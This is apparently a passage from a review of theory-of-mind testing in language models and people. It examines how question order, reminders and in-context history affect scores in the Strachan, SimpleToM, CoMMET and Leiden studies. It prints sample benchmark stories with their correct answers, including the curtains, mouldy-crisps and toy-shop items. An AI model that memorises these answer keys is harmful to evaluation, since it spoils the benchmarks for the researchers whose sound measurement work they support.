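The study also doesn't show how people or models would do with the questions in sequence. Wilson and colleagues' second experiment gives some evidence about people. One group of 30 got only the fifth-order question about each of two stories, and answered 15% correctly. Another group of 30 was first asked what the last character in the chain thinks, then got questions that added one character at a time until they reached the same fifth-order question. They answered 45% of the fifth-order questions correctly. Copying can't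 explain the improvement, because each question in the series had a different correct answer. The participants got no feedback, so they were building on their own answers, including any wrong ones.

The second group also got a practice story, encouragement to take their time and use pen and paper, and the promise of £10 for a perfect result. Wilson and colleagues say they can't tell which of these mattered. A smaller bonus had made no significant difference in their first experiment, which is weak evidence that money was not the main cause. The sequence may well have helped a lot, but a clean test would have to change only the sequence.

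Such questions can still be hard when people answer them in sequence. You et al. gave 20 people three stories that they could not reread, each followed by questions from the first order to the fifth. They got 58.3% right at the first order, 31.7% at the second and 11.7% at the fifth. The study had no second group that got the deeper questions without the earlier ones, so we can't say whether the earlier questions helped or confused people.

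## Many items in one chat: the Strachan study

Another way to treat people and models alike is to give each a whole test, which is the opposite of MoToMQA's design. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan and colleagues used five tests, which cover false beliefs, irony, hints, faux pas (remarks that hurt or embarrass someone because the speaker doesn't know something), and "strange stories", in which the reader has to explain a character's behaviour. About 50 people took each test and answered all of its items. Each model took each test 15 times, each time in a separate chat, and the earlier stories, questions and answers in that chat stayed in the context.

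The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. GPT-4 did well on four of the tests and did worse than people only on faux pas. LLaMA2-70B did worse than people on irony, hints and strange stories, but better on faux pas.

Carry-over can arise in two ways in such a chat. Each faux pas story has four questions, so when the model answers the last one, its context already contains three other questions about the same remark. By the fifth story, the context also contains four other stories and the model's answers about them. Those stories contain no facts about the current one, but they show what sort of question is coming and how the model has answered before. Strachan and colleagues tested for carry-over between stories, but not for the effect of earlier questions about a story on the answer to the last one.

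### Scores by position in the chat

For each model and test, Strachan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicted an item's score from its position in the chat. They left out the false-belief test because scores on it were perfect. The table gives the slopes, and a dagger marks those that were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

| Test | GPT-4 | LLaMA2-70B | GPT-3.5, fixed order | GPT-3.5, random order |
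|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 0.00 | −0.07 | 0.18† | 0.37† |
| Faux pas | 0.08 | 0.00 | −0.49† | −0.01 |
| Hints | −0.24 | −0.03 | 0.05 | not repeated |
| Strange stories | 0.10 | −0.15 | 0.78† | 0.01 |

A slope of −0.49 means the odds of a correct answer fall by 39% with each additional item. Going by the fixed-order results, GPT-3.5 got worse at faux pas and better at irony and strange stories as the chat went on.

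But every chat presented the items in the same order, which came from the original test. If the hardest stories come last, accuracy will fall during the chat even when earlier stories have no effect on the model's later answers. Because each story appears in only one position, the regression can't separate the effect of position from the difficulty of the story.

Item 1 of the faux pas test may be an example. Emma has missed the announcement that Alice won a story competition. Alice says she is sorry about Emma's story, and Emma asks what she means. The test question is whether Alice realised that Emma hadn't heard the results. She didn't when she spoke, but she presumably did a moment later, so Strachan and colleagues accepted "yes" as well as "no" for this item only. If item 1 also came first in the chat, as its number suggests, this lenient marking alone would make a model seem to get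 worse as the chat went on.

To separate the two explanations, the researchers reran GPT-3.5 on the three affected tests, shuffling the items for each chat. The slopes for faux pas and strange stories disappeared. With standard errors of 0.07 and 0.12, the new estimates are precise enough to rule out slopes as steep as the originals, so differences in difficulty between stories probably caused the original slopes.

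On irony, GPT-3.5 still made more errors early in the chat than late. The slope was 0.37, which means that a model with a 50% chance of getting one item right would have about an 86% chance five items later. This is good evidence that earlier stories affected later answers, but not necessarily that the model came to understand irony better. The shuffled test contained only ironic remarks, while the original also had sincere ones, so GPT-3.5 could have improved just by repeating the interpretation that had fit the previous stories.

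The study found no effect for GPT-4 and LLaMA2-70B, but these results are not conclusive. GPT-4 scored high on most of the tests, which left little room for improvement. The researchers shuffled the items only for GPT-3.5, so for the other two models, harder stories towards the end could have cancelled out a benefit from practice.

The slope can also be flat when a model copies its earlier answers heavily. Suppose a model either commits to an answer or hedges on the first faux pas story, with equal probability, and then repeats that choice for the rest of the chat. Its average score would be 50% at every position, so the slope would be zero, even though the first answer determined all the others. The copying would show up only as a split between chats with every answer right and chats with every answer wrong. GPT-4 can't have copied this rigidly, because its faux pas scores varied considerably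 from story to story. Detecting a milder tendency would require comparing these chats with chats that contain a single story.

### Why not one chat per item?

A reviewer with expertise in GPT models asked why the study had not used one chat per item, and whether this was to mimic people, who also answer many items in a row. The reviewer suggested giving every participant and every chat a single question, which would be a "cleaner design" and cheap to run with online panels. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the exchange in the article's *Peer Review Information* file.

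Strachan and colleagues replied that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had studied how item order affects people on these tests. They thought it unlikely that people would learn how to solve the tasks during one test. They worried more that a model might pick up on a regularity in the text, such as the first location mentioned being the right answer, so they had analysed position. They had kept the tests whole to preserve content validity, which is how fully a test covers what it is supposed to measure. Psychologists had already validated all of the tests except the one on irony. Content validity was not a concern for the new items they wrote for the revision, so they followed the reviewer's suggestion for those.

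The reply is more convincing for people than for models. A person must answer the whole test to get a total score, and psychologists validated the tests in that form. A model can answer each item in a separate chat and still get a total for the whole test. The better reason to keep the items in one chat is that people also received them together.

Neither side had data on whether adults learn during a test. Street and colleagues thought the risk serious enough to recruit tens of thousands of people for MoToMQA. Asking each person only one question also takes more participants than the reviewer implied. The five whole tests used about 250 people, while the follow-up with 15 separate false-belief items used 757.

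### Four questions about one remark

In one story from the faux pas test, Jill has just moved house and put up new curtains. Her friend Lisa comes round, says that the curtains are horrible, and hopes that Jill will get some new ones. The authors list the four questions in the review file:

| Question | Correct answer | What the wording gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Did somebody say something they should not have said? | Yes | Somebody may have |
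| What did they say that they should not have said? | That the curtains are horrible | The answer to the previous question is "yes" |
| A question about a fact in the story | Depends on the story | Probably nothing |
| Did Lisa know the curtains were new? | No | It matters that the curtains were new |

The supplement prints new stories of this type with all four questions in one block. If the models received them that way, they could read the second question before answering the first.

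People notice such hints. In another story, Uncle Tom says he doesn't like apple pie, when the pie in front of him is apple. One participant saw nothing "wrong" in what he said, but added, "if you're asking the question, probably that he doesn't like apple". This answer to the second question is correct, but the participant inferred it from the fact that the question was asked.

Something similar can happen with a model. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) told Claude about a man called Jake who puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. With its thinking mode off, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When the experimenters asked only "Why?", Claude began its reply with "You're right to question this!" and changed its answer to toys. A neutral request for a reason was enough to suggest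 that the answer was wrong. The experimenters gave the model partial credit.

Some researchers avoid the hint by asking the later questions only when they make sense. In *The relationship between neurocognition and symptomatology in people with schizophrenia*, a research assistant read faux pas stories aloud. The assistant asked who had said something awkward, and why, only if the participant had answered "yes" to the opening question. In *Faux Pas Recognition Test*, Stone and Baron-Cohen (1998) instruct experimenters to ask the factual control questions after either answer, so a participant who misses the faux pas can still show that they followed the story.

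Stories without a faux pas help too. *Faux Pas Recognition Test (Child Version)* (Baron-Cohen, O'Riordan and colleagues, 1999) included ten stories with a faux pas and ten without. In Strachan and colleagues' test, the correct answer was always "yes" to the first question and "no" to the last, so a respondent could get both right by learning the pattern from earlier stories or by already being biased towards those answers. A reviewer who specialises in theory of mind asked GPT-4 the first question 15 times without a story, and it nearly always answered "yes".

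The authors pointed out that they had scored only the last question, on which a bias towards "yes" would lower the score. Just two of the GPT models' wrong answers were "yes". In the rest, the models gave no definite answer, for example replying that there wasn't enough information. But the authors accepted that a bias towards "no" was a real concern, since a model that always answers that the speaker didn't know would get a perfect score.

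They tested for this with new stories in three versions, and gave each person and each chat only one. In one story, Amanda meets Michael, a once awkward classmate who used to write poetry, at a school reunion. She either tells him about an awkward poet from her class who she hopes isn't there, asks him where the bar is, or asks whether he still writes poetry. The test question was whether it was more likely that she knew or didn't know that he was the boy from her class. People's answers and the GPT models' answers varied to fit what she said. LLaMA2-70B's answers were no different when she asked about the poetry than when she asked about the bar, so its high score on the original test probably came largely from a bias towards "didn't know".

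All three versions included the question "What did they say that they should not have said?", even when nobody had said anything they shouldn't have. Because the questions gave the same hints in every version, the hints can't explain why the answers differed.

### One answer or all four

In the original children's study, a child passed a story only by answering all four questions correctly. When Strachan and colleagues rescored their data by this rule, the models' results barely changed, but people's scores fell significantly. The main cause was the first question, which a sizeable minority of people took to be about blame. One answered, "no he didn't say anything wrong because he didn't know". This person understood what the last question is meant to test, but fails the story under the four-question rule.

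Such answers also show a drawback of asking the later questions only after a "yes". The wording of those questions would no longer reveal the answer to the earlier one, but these participants would never reach the question they could answer best. Even under the stricter rule, people scored an estimated 27 percentage points above GPT-4, and LLaMA2-70B scored 13 points above people, so the ranking doesn't depend on which rule is used.

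Rewording the last question changed the GPT models' scores far more than relaxing the scoring rule did. The original rule accepted only a definite "no" to "Did Lisa know?" Accepting answers that mentioned "no" as one possibility raised the scores only slightly. Asking whether the speaker was more likely to have known or not known raised them a great deal. Strachan and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 could infer what the speaker knew but was too cautious to commit to an answer.

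An experiment with the adult version of the test suggests the same thing. In *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models*, Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4 scored 92%, close to the 95% that an earlier study had reported for adults. They put its score in the Strachan study at about 60%. But they told the model to choose the single most likely answer, scored six questions per story instead of one, and recorded hedging separately instead of marking it wrong. They may also have used a newer version of GPT-4. With so many changes, we can't tell from the 32-point gap whether the earlier stories in the chat had made GPT-4 more cautious.

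### Altered false-belief stories in fresh chats

The theory-of-mind reviewer also complained that the study's new false-belief stories were too close to the standard ones, which appear many times in models' training data. In response, Strachan and colleagues adapted four alterations proposed by Ullman (2023), on the assumption that they wouldn't matter to anyone with a theory of mind. In the standard story, Lucy puts a carton of juice in the cupboard and goes to school, and Mia moves it to the fridge. The question is where Lucy will look when she comes back.

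| Version | What changes | How people did |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent | The containers are see-through | Failed |
| Preposition | The juice is on the cupboard, then on the fridge, and Lucy looks around when she returns | Failed |
| Testimony | Mia texts Lucy that she is going to move the juice, and Lucy believes her | Did better |
| Mover | The question is where Mia will look | Did better |

In all four variants, the expected answer is the place Mia moved the juice to. There were 15 items, made up of three stories in five versions each, including the standard one. The researchers ran each item in 15 fresh chats and gave it to a new sample of about 50 people, for a total of 757 people.

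Giving each person only one version was a good choice because the versions are so similar. Someone who had just answered "the cupboard" for the standard story might repeat it for the transparent one, or might notice what had changed and realise it must matter. Neither could happen here, and people still tended to say that Lucy would look where she had left the juice. Nobody had checked this with people before, and the result makes failure on these two versions poor evidence that a model lacks a theory of mind.

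The answer key is also debatable. Lucy can't discover that the juice has moved until she enters the kitchen, and the transparent story ends with the statement that she doesn't know what happened while she was away. "Where she left it" is a reasonable answer if a reader takes the question to mean where she will look first.

Both GPT models failed the transparent, preposition and testimony versions. People fail some of these too, but the reviewer objected that the models seemed much worse and that nobody had examined whether people failed in the same way. The authors replied that the models' failures are hard to interpret, since a model might be sticking to the familiar script or might not understand transparency. That is a fair answer for the see-through containers, but not for the testimony version, where Lucy only needs to believe a text message and people did much better than the GPT models.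 The familiar script is the more likely explanation there, and a fresh chat can't remove what a model learned in training.

Newer models have largely overcome that problem. De Haan and colleagues wrote new stories on the same principles and gave them to GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini, all with reasoning turned on. All four solved the testimony version. None got any credit for the preposition version, and only GPT-5 got as much as half credit on the transparent version. People failed the same two versions. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the models struggle because the task requires picturing the scene. But people can do that and gave the same answers as the models, so the problem may well lie in the stories.

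## Putting an earlier answer back into the prompt: the SimpleToM experiment

In the Strachan study's faux pas test, the models always had the earlier questions about a story in their context, so we can't tell how much those questions helped. In *SimpleToM*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) asked models every question alone, then repeated some questions with one earlier question and the model's own answer to it in the prompt.

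Each of SimpleToM's 1,147 stories has two sentences. One of them, slightly reworded, goes like this:

> There are mouldy crisps in the tube. Mary takes the tube from the supermarket shelf and walks to the till.

The first question is whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould, and the answer is no. The second is whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould. She will pay, but only because she doesn't know about it. The third is whether it was reasonable that she paid and did not report the mould. It was, for the same reason. Because the third question includes what Mary did, it reveals the answer to the second, so asking all three in a batch would spoil the test.

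These are first-order stories, because every question depends on what a single character knows. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about second-order questions.

In every story, the reader has to infer from everyday knowledge that the character doesn't know the key fact. Mary, for example, can't see into a closed tube. Other stories involve hidden faults in second-hand goods, cheating that nobody witnessed, and containers with misleading labels. Language models wrote 3,600 candidate stories, and Gu and colleagues kept only those in which none of three crowdworkers found a problem.

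### Scores when each question is asked alone

Each question has two options, so guessing would give 50%. The table shows some of the 21 models, including GPT-5, which Gu and colleagues added in a later version of the paper. The last four are reasoning models.

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5% | 7.6% | 29.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
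| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1 | 98.6% | 58.8% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

Scores far below 50% can't come from guessing. GPT-3.5 nearly always predicted that a character would act on a fact she had no way of knowing. Llama-3.1-405B almost always answered correctly that the character was unaware, yet it labelled her sensible action unreasonable in nine out of ten stories.

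The wording of the judgment question may partly explain the low scores. Saying that Mary paid "and not" that she reported the mould makes it sound as if she had considered reporting it. Gu and colleagues tried several other wordings on three strong models, and none of the models scored above 30%. But every rewording they print still contrasts what Mary did with what she didn't do, and that contrast may still have misled the models.

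The correct answers also follow the same pattern in every story: the character is unaware of the hidden fact, acts accordingly, and is reasonable to do so. This was deliberate, because a story in which Mary knows about the mould can't show whether a model is reasoning from her knowledge or from its own. But a model can then score well just by favouring answers that fit the pattern. In *Jev-ToM*, Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026) tested a small model called OpenJev-0.6B on 297 of the stories. It got only 3.7% of the awareness questions right, but 83.5% of the behaviour and judgment questions. A model that thinks nearly every character knows the hidden fact should do badly on those, so its high score probably reflects a bias towards ordinary actions and approving judgments.

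### The model's own answer as a reminder

In the reminder experiment, Gu and colleagues put the awareness question and the model's own answer between the story and the new question. This is an own-answer history with one question. They used the same reminder for judgment questions, without adding the behaviour question.

The researchers also tried instructions that don't supply an answer. In one version, they told the model to consider everyone's mental state. In a more specific version, they also told it to think about what each person is or isn't aware of. They then asked models to reason step by step in writing, with and without the hint about awareness. Each cell below gives the behaviour score, then the judgment score.

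| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked alone | 49.5% / 15.3% | 58.2% / 10.0% | 67.0% / 24.9% |
| Reminder | 82.8% / 42.2% | 89.5% / 25.8% | 96.9% / 84.1% |
| General instruction | 47.3% / 14.9% | 64.5% / 9.9% | 68.9% / 27.1% |
| Instruction about awareness | 68.6% / 20.5% | 83.3% / 15.4% | 88.9% / 52.2% |
| Step by step | 62.8% / 39.2% | 57.2% / 35.2% | 77.2% / 39.4% |
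| Step by step, about awareness | 87.4% / 86.7% | 87.5% / 79.9% | 92.7% / 77.8% |
| The same, with the reminder | 93.5% / 94.7% | 94.9% / 90.7% | 96.9% / 96.5% |

With the reminder, all three models gain about 30 points on behaviour. On judgment, Claude gains 59 points and Llama only 16, which leaves Llama well below chance. The general instruction has almost no effect, and on behaviour, ordinary step-by-step reasoning helps less than the reminder.

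The effect on whole stories is even larger. When Claude gets each question alone, it answers all three correctly on at most 24.9% of the stories, because that is its score on the judgment question. With the reminder, its error rates on the three questions add up to 21.1%, so it answers all three correctly on at least 78.9% of the stories.

These three models were nearly always right about awareness, so their own answers were nearly always the correct ones. Correcting the rest could have added at most 4.4 points to GPT-4o's behaviour score. GPT-3.5 was wrong about awareness in most stories, and the reminder only raised its behaviour score from 7.6% to 12.2%. (Experiments on conversational reading comprehension measure the harm from wrong earlier answers more directly.)

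With a reminder, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 38.5% to 59.8% on behaviour but fell from 54.6% to 27.2% on judgment. The 54.6% was probably close to guesswork, because in a third of the stories the model got the behaviour wrong and the judgment right. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) tested the same model by comparing the probabilities it gave to the answer options, instead of having it write the letter of its answer. Under this scoring, it got only 26.2% on judgment without a reminder. Its behaviour score still rose with the reminder, from 28.9% to 63.2%.

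### Information or hint?

The reminder contains an answer, which is information about Mary, and a question, which hints that her awareness matters. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the reminder also alerts the model in this way. To find out which part helps, an experimenter could change what comes before the behaviour question:

- **A neutral question with its answer**, such as where Mary found the tube. If this helps too, some of the gain comes merely from having an answered question in the context.
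- **The awareness question without an answer.** This keeps the hint and removes the information.
- **The awareness question with the wrong answer.** A model that relies on the answer should now predict that Mary reports the mould. A model that only needed the hint can work out for itself that she doesn't know.

Gu and colleagues ran none of these controls. Chung and colleagues ran the second, and something close to the third, using 200 behaviour questions from SimpleToM. They tested Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed options and gives a probability for each.

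| Added to the prompt | Jev's behaviour score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.0% |
| Awareness question, no answer | 80.5% |
| Awareness question and Jev's own answer | 88.5% |
| Awareness question and the opposite answer | 75.5% |
| Awareness question and "No" every time | 88.5% |

The hint from the question alone accounts for 15.5 of the 23.5 points that Jev gained, or about two-thirds. The answer also matters, because reversing it lowered Jev's score by 13 points. Even with the reversed answer, which was wrong in 91% of the stories, Jev did better than with no earlier question. But this prompt, unlike Gu and colleagues', included a warning that the earlier answer might be incorrect. Without that warning, Jev might have followed a wrong answer more often.

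In SimpleToM, the correct answer about awareness is always "No", so the last row shows the results when the earlier answer in the prompt is correct. Jev made exactly the same choices there as when the prompt contained its own answers, including in the 18 stories where its own answer was wrong.

The question alone might help only because asking whether Mary is likely to be aware of something can suggest that she isn't, which is always true in SimpleToM. Chung and colleagues also used BigToM, a benchmark where they balanced stories in which the character's belief is true against stories in which it is false, so a hint that the character is unaware would hurt about as often as it helped. Jev's score still rose from 92% to 98% with the question alone, and adding Jev's own answer brought no further gain. The rise is only 12 more correct answers out of 200, but it suggests that the question made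 Jev take the character's belief into account.

Four other models of the same kind gained little or did worse. A correct intermediate answer doesn't help much if a model can't work out what follows from it. OpenJev-0.6B's score on SimpleToM fell from 69.5% to 59.0% when the prompt included the earlier question alone, and to 51.5% when it also included the answer "No".

For the chat models, the instruction about awareness comes closest to a hint without an answer. On behaviour, it produced 57% of the reminder's gain for GPT-4o, 80% for Llama-3.1-405B and 73% for Claude, similar to Jev's result. On judgment, it produced less than half of the gain for every model. But when the models could also reason in writing, and so could write down for themselves that the character didn't know, the same hint brought judgment scores to between 78% and 87%.

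One story shows why step-by-step reasoning needs the instruction about awareness. Emily has a venomous snake in her toolbox, and her neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. When asked only to reason step by step, GPT-4o wrote that the snake was dangerous and concluded that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. Its reasoning didn't address whether the neighbour knew about the snake. With the instruction, it wrote that he didn't know and predicted that he would offer to help carry the toolbox.

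None of these experiments includes a neutral earlier question. Saxena and colleagues did test prompts that included solved questions about other stories, which contain no information about the character in the current one. With examples from unrelated kinds of situation, GPT-oss-20B's judgment score rose from 3.1% to 42.2%. Saxena and colleagues caution that the examples may have taught the model which kind of answer tends to be right. This is a serious concern because the right answer in this benchmark is always "reasonable", and it is another reason to start a fresh context for each story.

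### Writing out the character's perspective first

Some prompting methods have the model produce the intermediate step itself. In SimToM, the model first writes down what the character knows, then answers the question from that list. SymbolicToM instead keeps a record of who believes what as the story goes on, including beliefs about other people's beliefs.

In *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026), SimToM raised Llama-3-70B's score for predicting behaviour on SimpleToM from 75.6% to 93.0%. The model already got 96.8% of the awareness questions right, so it mostly needed to use that knowledge when predicting behaviour.

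The gains are smaller on some other benchmarks. When Saxena and colleagues used a simplified version of SymbolicToM with Llama-3.1-8B, the model's accuracy on Hi-ToM, which asks about nested beliefs, rose from 41.4% to 47.5%. *UniToMBench* (2025) reports that SimToM helped models on some tasks but introduced new problems with ambiguity.

Even perfect intermediate answers may not help much. DynToM, another benchmark in the Saxena study, follows two characters through five scenes and asks how their mental states change. Saxena and colleagues gave models a table with the correct beliefs, emotions, intentions and actions for each scene. Llama-3.1-8B's overall accuracy rose only from 19.7% to 22.0%, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 35.7% to 42.2%. The models still had to compare the scenes, which they did poorly. In SimpleToM, once a model has established that Mary doesn't know about the mould, there is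 very little left to work out, so we shouldn't expect an earlier answer to produce a 30-point gain on harder material.

### Models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model could infer whether Mary knows about the mould before answering, and then it wouldn't need the experimenter's reminder. Some models seem to do this fairly often. When Gu and colleagues asked each question alone, o1-preview got 84.1% of the behaviour questions right and DeepSeek-R1 got 73.8%, both higher than every model without built-in reasoning.

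But GPT-5 scored 64.4%, slightly below the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which answered without reasoning. Raising o1's reasoning effort increased its score only from 58.8% to 60.2%, which is within the margin of error.

The content of a model's reasoning seems to matter more than its length. On behaviour questions, o1-preview produced an average of 536 tokens, most of them presumably hidden reasoning. GPT-4o produced 230 when it reasoned step by step with the hint about awareness, yet it scored slightly higher, at 87.4%, and beat o1-preview by 27 points on judgment questions. Gu and colleagues didn't give the reminder to reasoning models, so we don't know how much of GPT-5's gap it would close.

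Chung and colleagues tested two newer models on a subset of SimpleToM, again asking each question alone. GPT-5.6-Luna, set to low reasoning effort, got 87.2% of the awareness questions right but only 31.0% of the behaviour and judgment questions combined. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with its thinking mode off, scored 90.2% and 55.4%. The gap therefore persists in some newer models, but both of these are inexpensive and did little or no reasoning in this test, so their scores are weak evidence about the best models of 2026.

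Reasoning models do better when a story draws attention to what a character believes, as the text-message story did for all four models in the study by de Haan and colleagues. SimpleToM's stories contain no such cue, so they are a harder test of whether a model will think about what a character is aware of without being prompted.

### Which score to compare with people's

Gu and colleagues interpret the low scores on isolated questions as a real failure to apply knowledge. They give the example of an AI assistant that has read that a restaurant's burgers contain a banned hormone. To warn an athlete who eats there, the assistant has to infer that he doesn't know about the hormone, and nobody will first ask it whether he does.

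Alternatively, a model asked each question alone may miss a step that people get from the order of the questions. Saxena and colleagues make a related distinction between "capacity limitation" and "latent competence". They take the gains from reminders and examples as evidence that standard testing understates what models can do, but they don't claim that these gains rule out limits on the models' abilities.

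The behaviour results show that the strong chat models can usually infer "she will pay" from "she doesn't know" when given the reminder, but often fail to consider what she knows without it. That is a weakness in an assistant, but a narrower one than being unable to use the knowledge. Children similarly do better on a second-order belief question after a question about ignorance. The evidence for a hidden ability is weaker for judgment, where Llama-3.1-405B scored only 25.8% even with the reminder.

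Gu and colleagues collected human answers to all three questions about 50 of the stories, and people's accuracy dropped much less than the models' from awareness to behaviour and judgment. Whether this shows that people don't share the weakness depends on how they were questioned, and the paper doesn't say whether the same person answered all three questions about a story. If so, and if the questions came in order, people had already considered Mary's awareness when they predicted what she would do, so their accuracy should be compared with GPT-4o's 82.8% with the reminder. If each person answered only one of the questions about a story, the right comparison is GPT-4o's 49.5% without it.

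The crowdworkers who checked the stories had even more help than the models that got the reminder. They read in their instructions that the character was not aware of the key fact. They then judged whether she was unlikely to notice it, and after that whether she would take the proposed action if she was unaware. Their agreement is good evidence that the answers are correct, but it doesn't measure how often people would think of Mary's ignorance without being told. To measure that, an experimenter would have to give some people the behaviour question alone and others the awareness question first.

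## Model tests that keep the order of the children's questions

The SimpleToM reminder showed a model one earlier question and answer. Other researchers have copied more of how an adult tests a child. A group at Leiden University gave models classic false-belief stories with follow-up questions and scored the explanations as well as the answers. In CoMMET, the benchmark modelled on the booklet task, Chen and colleagues also present the story in parts and correct mistakes along the way.

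### "Why?" as the only follow-up

Van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2023) compared 11 models with 73 schoolchildren in the Netherlands. (Their paper, *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, shares its main title with the 2025 survey of story benchmarks.) Their second-order story is the ice-cream story with new names and places. The ice-cream man moves from the fountain to the swings. He tells Sally, then tells Anne without Sally knowing. Sally later hears that Anne has gone to buy ice cream.

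The researchers asked where Sally thinks Anne went, and the correct answer was the fountain. They then asked "Why?" and wanted the explanation that Sally doesn't know the man had told Anne.

The models received the belief question with only an instruction and the story before it. Only the prompt for "Why?" included an earlier answer. For the seven models trained to follow instructions, this was the model's own answer. For the four base models, which have only learned to continue text, the researchers pasted in the correct answer because the models' output went off track so often. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that this gave the base models an advantage, because the children and the other models might have to explain a wrong answer.

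The scoring made that advantage large. A correct answer earned one point, two raters agreed on a mark from zero to two for the explanation, and the researchers divided the total by three. A model that wrongly answered "to the swings" and then explained that answer would earn nothing. A base model that made the same mistake could still earn two of the three points by explaining the correct answer in its prompt. Even so, the base models scored no higher than the children on second-order stories.

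Only the 37 children aged seven and eight took this test. They read the stories on a screen with drawings and typed their answers. They could reread the story, so they had it available much as a model does. They averaged 0.45 on the first-order story and 0.225 on the second-order one.

The second figure is an average score, not a pass rate. A child who typed "to the fountain" and no explanation would score 0.33, well above the average. If wrong answers earned nothing for their explanations, the share of children who answered correctly could be anywhere from 22.5% to 67.5%. Van Duijn and colleagues attribute the low scores partly to the reading and typing and partly to the children having to explain their answers. Van Dijk (2025) notes in *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines*, which reprints the study, that the individual scores are public, so anyone could work out how many children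 gave the right answer.

"Child level" was therefore an easy standard, but most models did not meet it on second-order belief. Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had averages above the children's, over three versions of the story: the original, one with changed details such as the names and objects, and a new second-order story. On the new story, both models scored well below the children. The possible scores for one story are 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, so both must have scored zero. The conclusion about GPT-4's second-order reasoning is thus based on three stories, including this one.

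The 36 children aged nine and ten took a different test, called Imposing Memory, which has two long stories and 22 statements to judge true or false, ten about nested mental states and twelve about facts. The children judged the statements one after another, while the models got each statement in a fresh context. Almost all the instruction-trained models did worse than the children. Van Duijn and colleagues isolated the statements to prevent the models from learning during the test, but the children could still learn as they went, which could explain some of their lead.

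### Asking first what is really the case

For their 2026 tests, de Haan and colleagues, also at Leiden, changed the order of questions in the false-belief stories. They first asked about the actual state of the world, such as where the ice-cream man is now, and then asked the belief question with that exchange still in the context. If a model's reasoning was hidden or absent, they also asked it why the character held the belief. For the other models, they graded the visible reasoning as the explanation.

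With Claude and GPT-5, the context also kept the model's reasoning about the first question. This is closer to the human case, because people remember some of what they thought as well as what they said. But it means a model may have worked out who knows what before it gets the belief question. De Haan and colleagues found that models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that a story was a classic false-belief test, and a remark like that is a strong hint if it stays in the context.

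Claude, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 all got full marks on three second-order stories, Claude with its thinking mode both on and off. Grok 3 mini failed one story because it mixed up what two characters knew. The marking was stricter than in 2023, since a correct answer with incorrect reasoning now scored zero instead of a third.

Copying the previous answer can't explain these results, because in the ice-cream story the answer to the reality question, "at the swings", is wrong for the belief question. The reality question may still have helped by drawing attention to the difference between the facts and Sally's view of them, but with scores this high there is no way to tell. The models were also about two years newer, and the 2023 materials had been public in the meantime. De Haan and colleagues caution that models may succeed because the test is so well known and all three stories have the same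 structure.

Current models get many second-order belief questions wrong. On the harder stories by You and colleagues, where each layer of belief depends on a different event, GPT-6 Sol got 62% of the second-order questions right and Claude Opus 5.5 got 33%, both without extended thinking. But the Leiden stories are now too easy to show whether an earlier question makes a difference.

### The toy-shop story in full

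CoMMET leaves more room for improvement. It has 591 stories with 1,976 questions, an average of just over three per story. The text alone is enough to answer the questions for 399 of the stories, and the other 192 also require pictures. Gemini 3.0 Pro based each story on an item from the children's booklet, and three people checked and corrected the stories.

The story about Leo and the toy shop is an example of what Chen and colleagues call second-order belief and desire. The model gets it in four parts:

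| New part of the story | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Leo asks for a red race car, then shouts that he wants a blue robot instead. Mom doesn't hear. | What does Mom think Leo wants? | The race car |
| The cars are sold out, so Mom buys a robot. She tells Leo that the shop had run out of the toy he asked for. | Why does Mom say that? | She still thinks he wants the car, and there are none left |
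| Leo is sad that he won't get the robot, but he takes the bag. | What toy does Leo want? | The robot |
| (nothing new) | What toy did Mom put in the bag? | The robot |
| Leo opens the bag, finds the robot and looks very surprised. | Why is Leo surprised? | He didn't realise Mom hadn't heard him, so he thought she meant that the robots were sold out |

Only the last question depends on a second-order belief, Leo's mistaken belief that Mom knows he wants the robot. The first question is about a first-order belief, and the third and fourth check whether the model has followed the story.

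Delivering the story in parts also keeps a model from using later events to answer earlier questions. When it answers the first question, it has not yet seen Mom's apology, which would reveal that she still has the race car in mind. A benchmark that prints the whole story before every question lets the model use that clue.

Most errors on this kind of story occur at the final question. The most common is to answer that Leo believed his mother didn't know he had changed his mind. She didn't know, but Leo was unaware of that, so the model in effect attributes to him information that it has and he lacks.

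The feedback may encourage this mistake. A model that answers the first question correctly gets a message confirming that Mom thinks Leo still wants the race car. This fact stays prominent in the context until the model has to explain what Leo thought, which could lead the model to assume that Leo knows it too. A model could also make this error without any history, but Chen and colleagues didn't test for that.

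### Who gets all five questions right

Chen and colleagues count a story as correct only if every answer is correct. The reported percentages imply that there are 21 text-complete stories about second-order belief and desire, so the results are easier to judge as counts:

| | Text only | Text and pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 6 of 21 (28.6%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 of 21 (47.6%) | 12 of 21 (57.1%) |
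| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 8 of 21 (38.1%) | 9 of 21 (42.9%) |
| GPT-4o | 6 of 21 (28.6%) | 6 of 21 (28.6%) |
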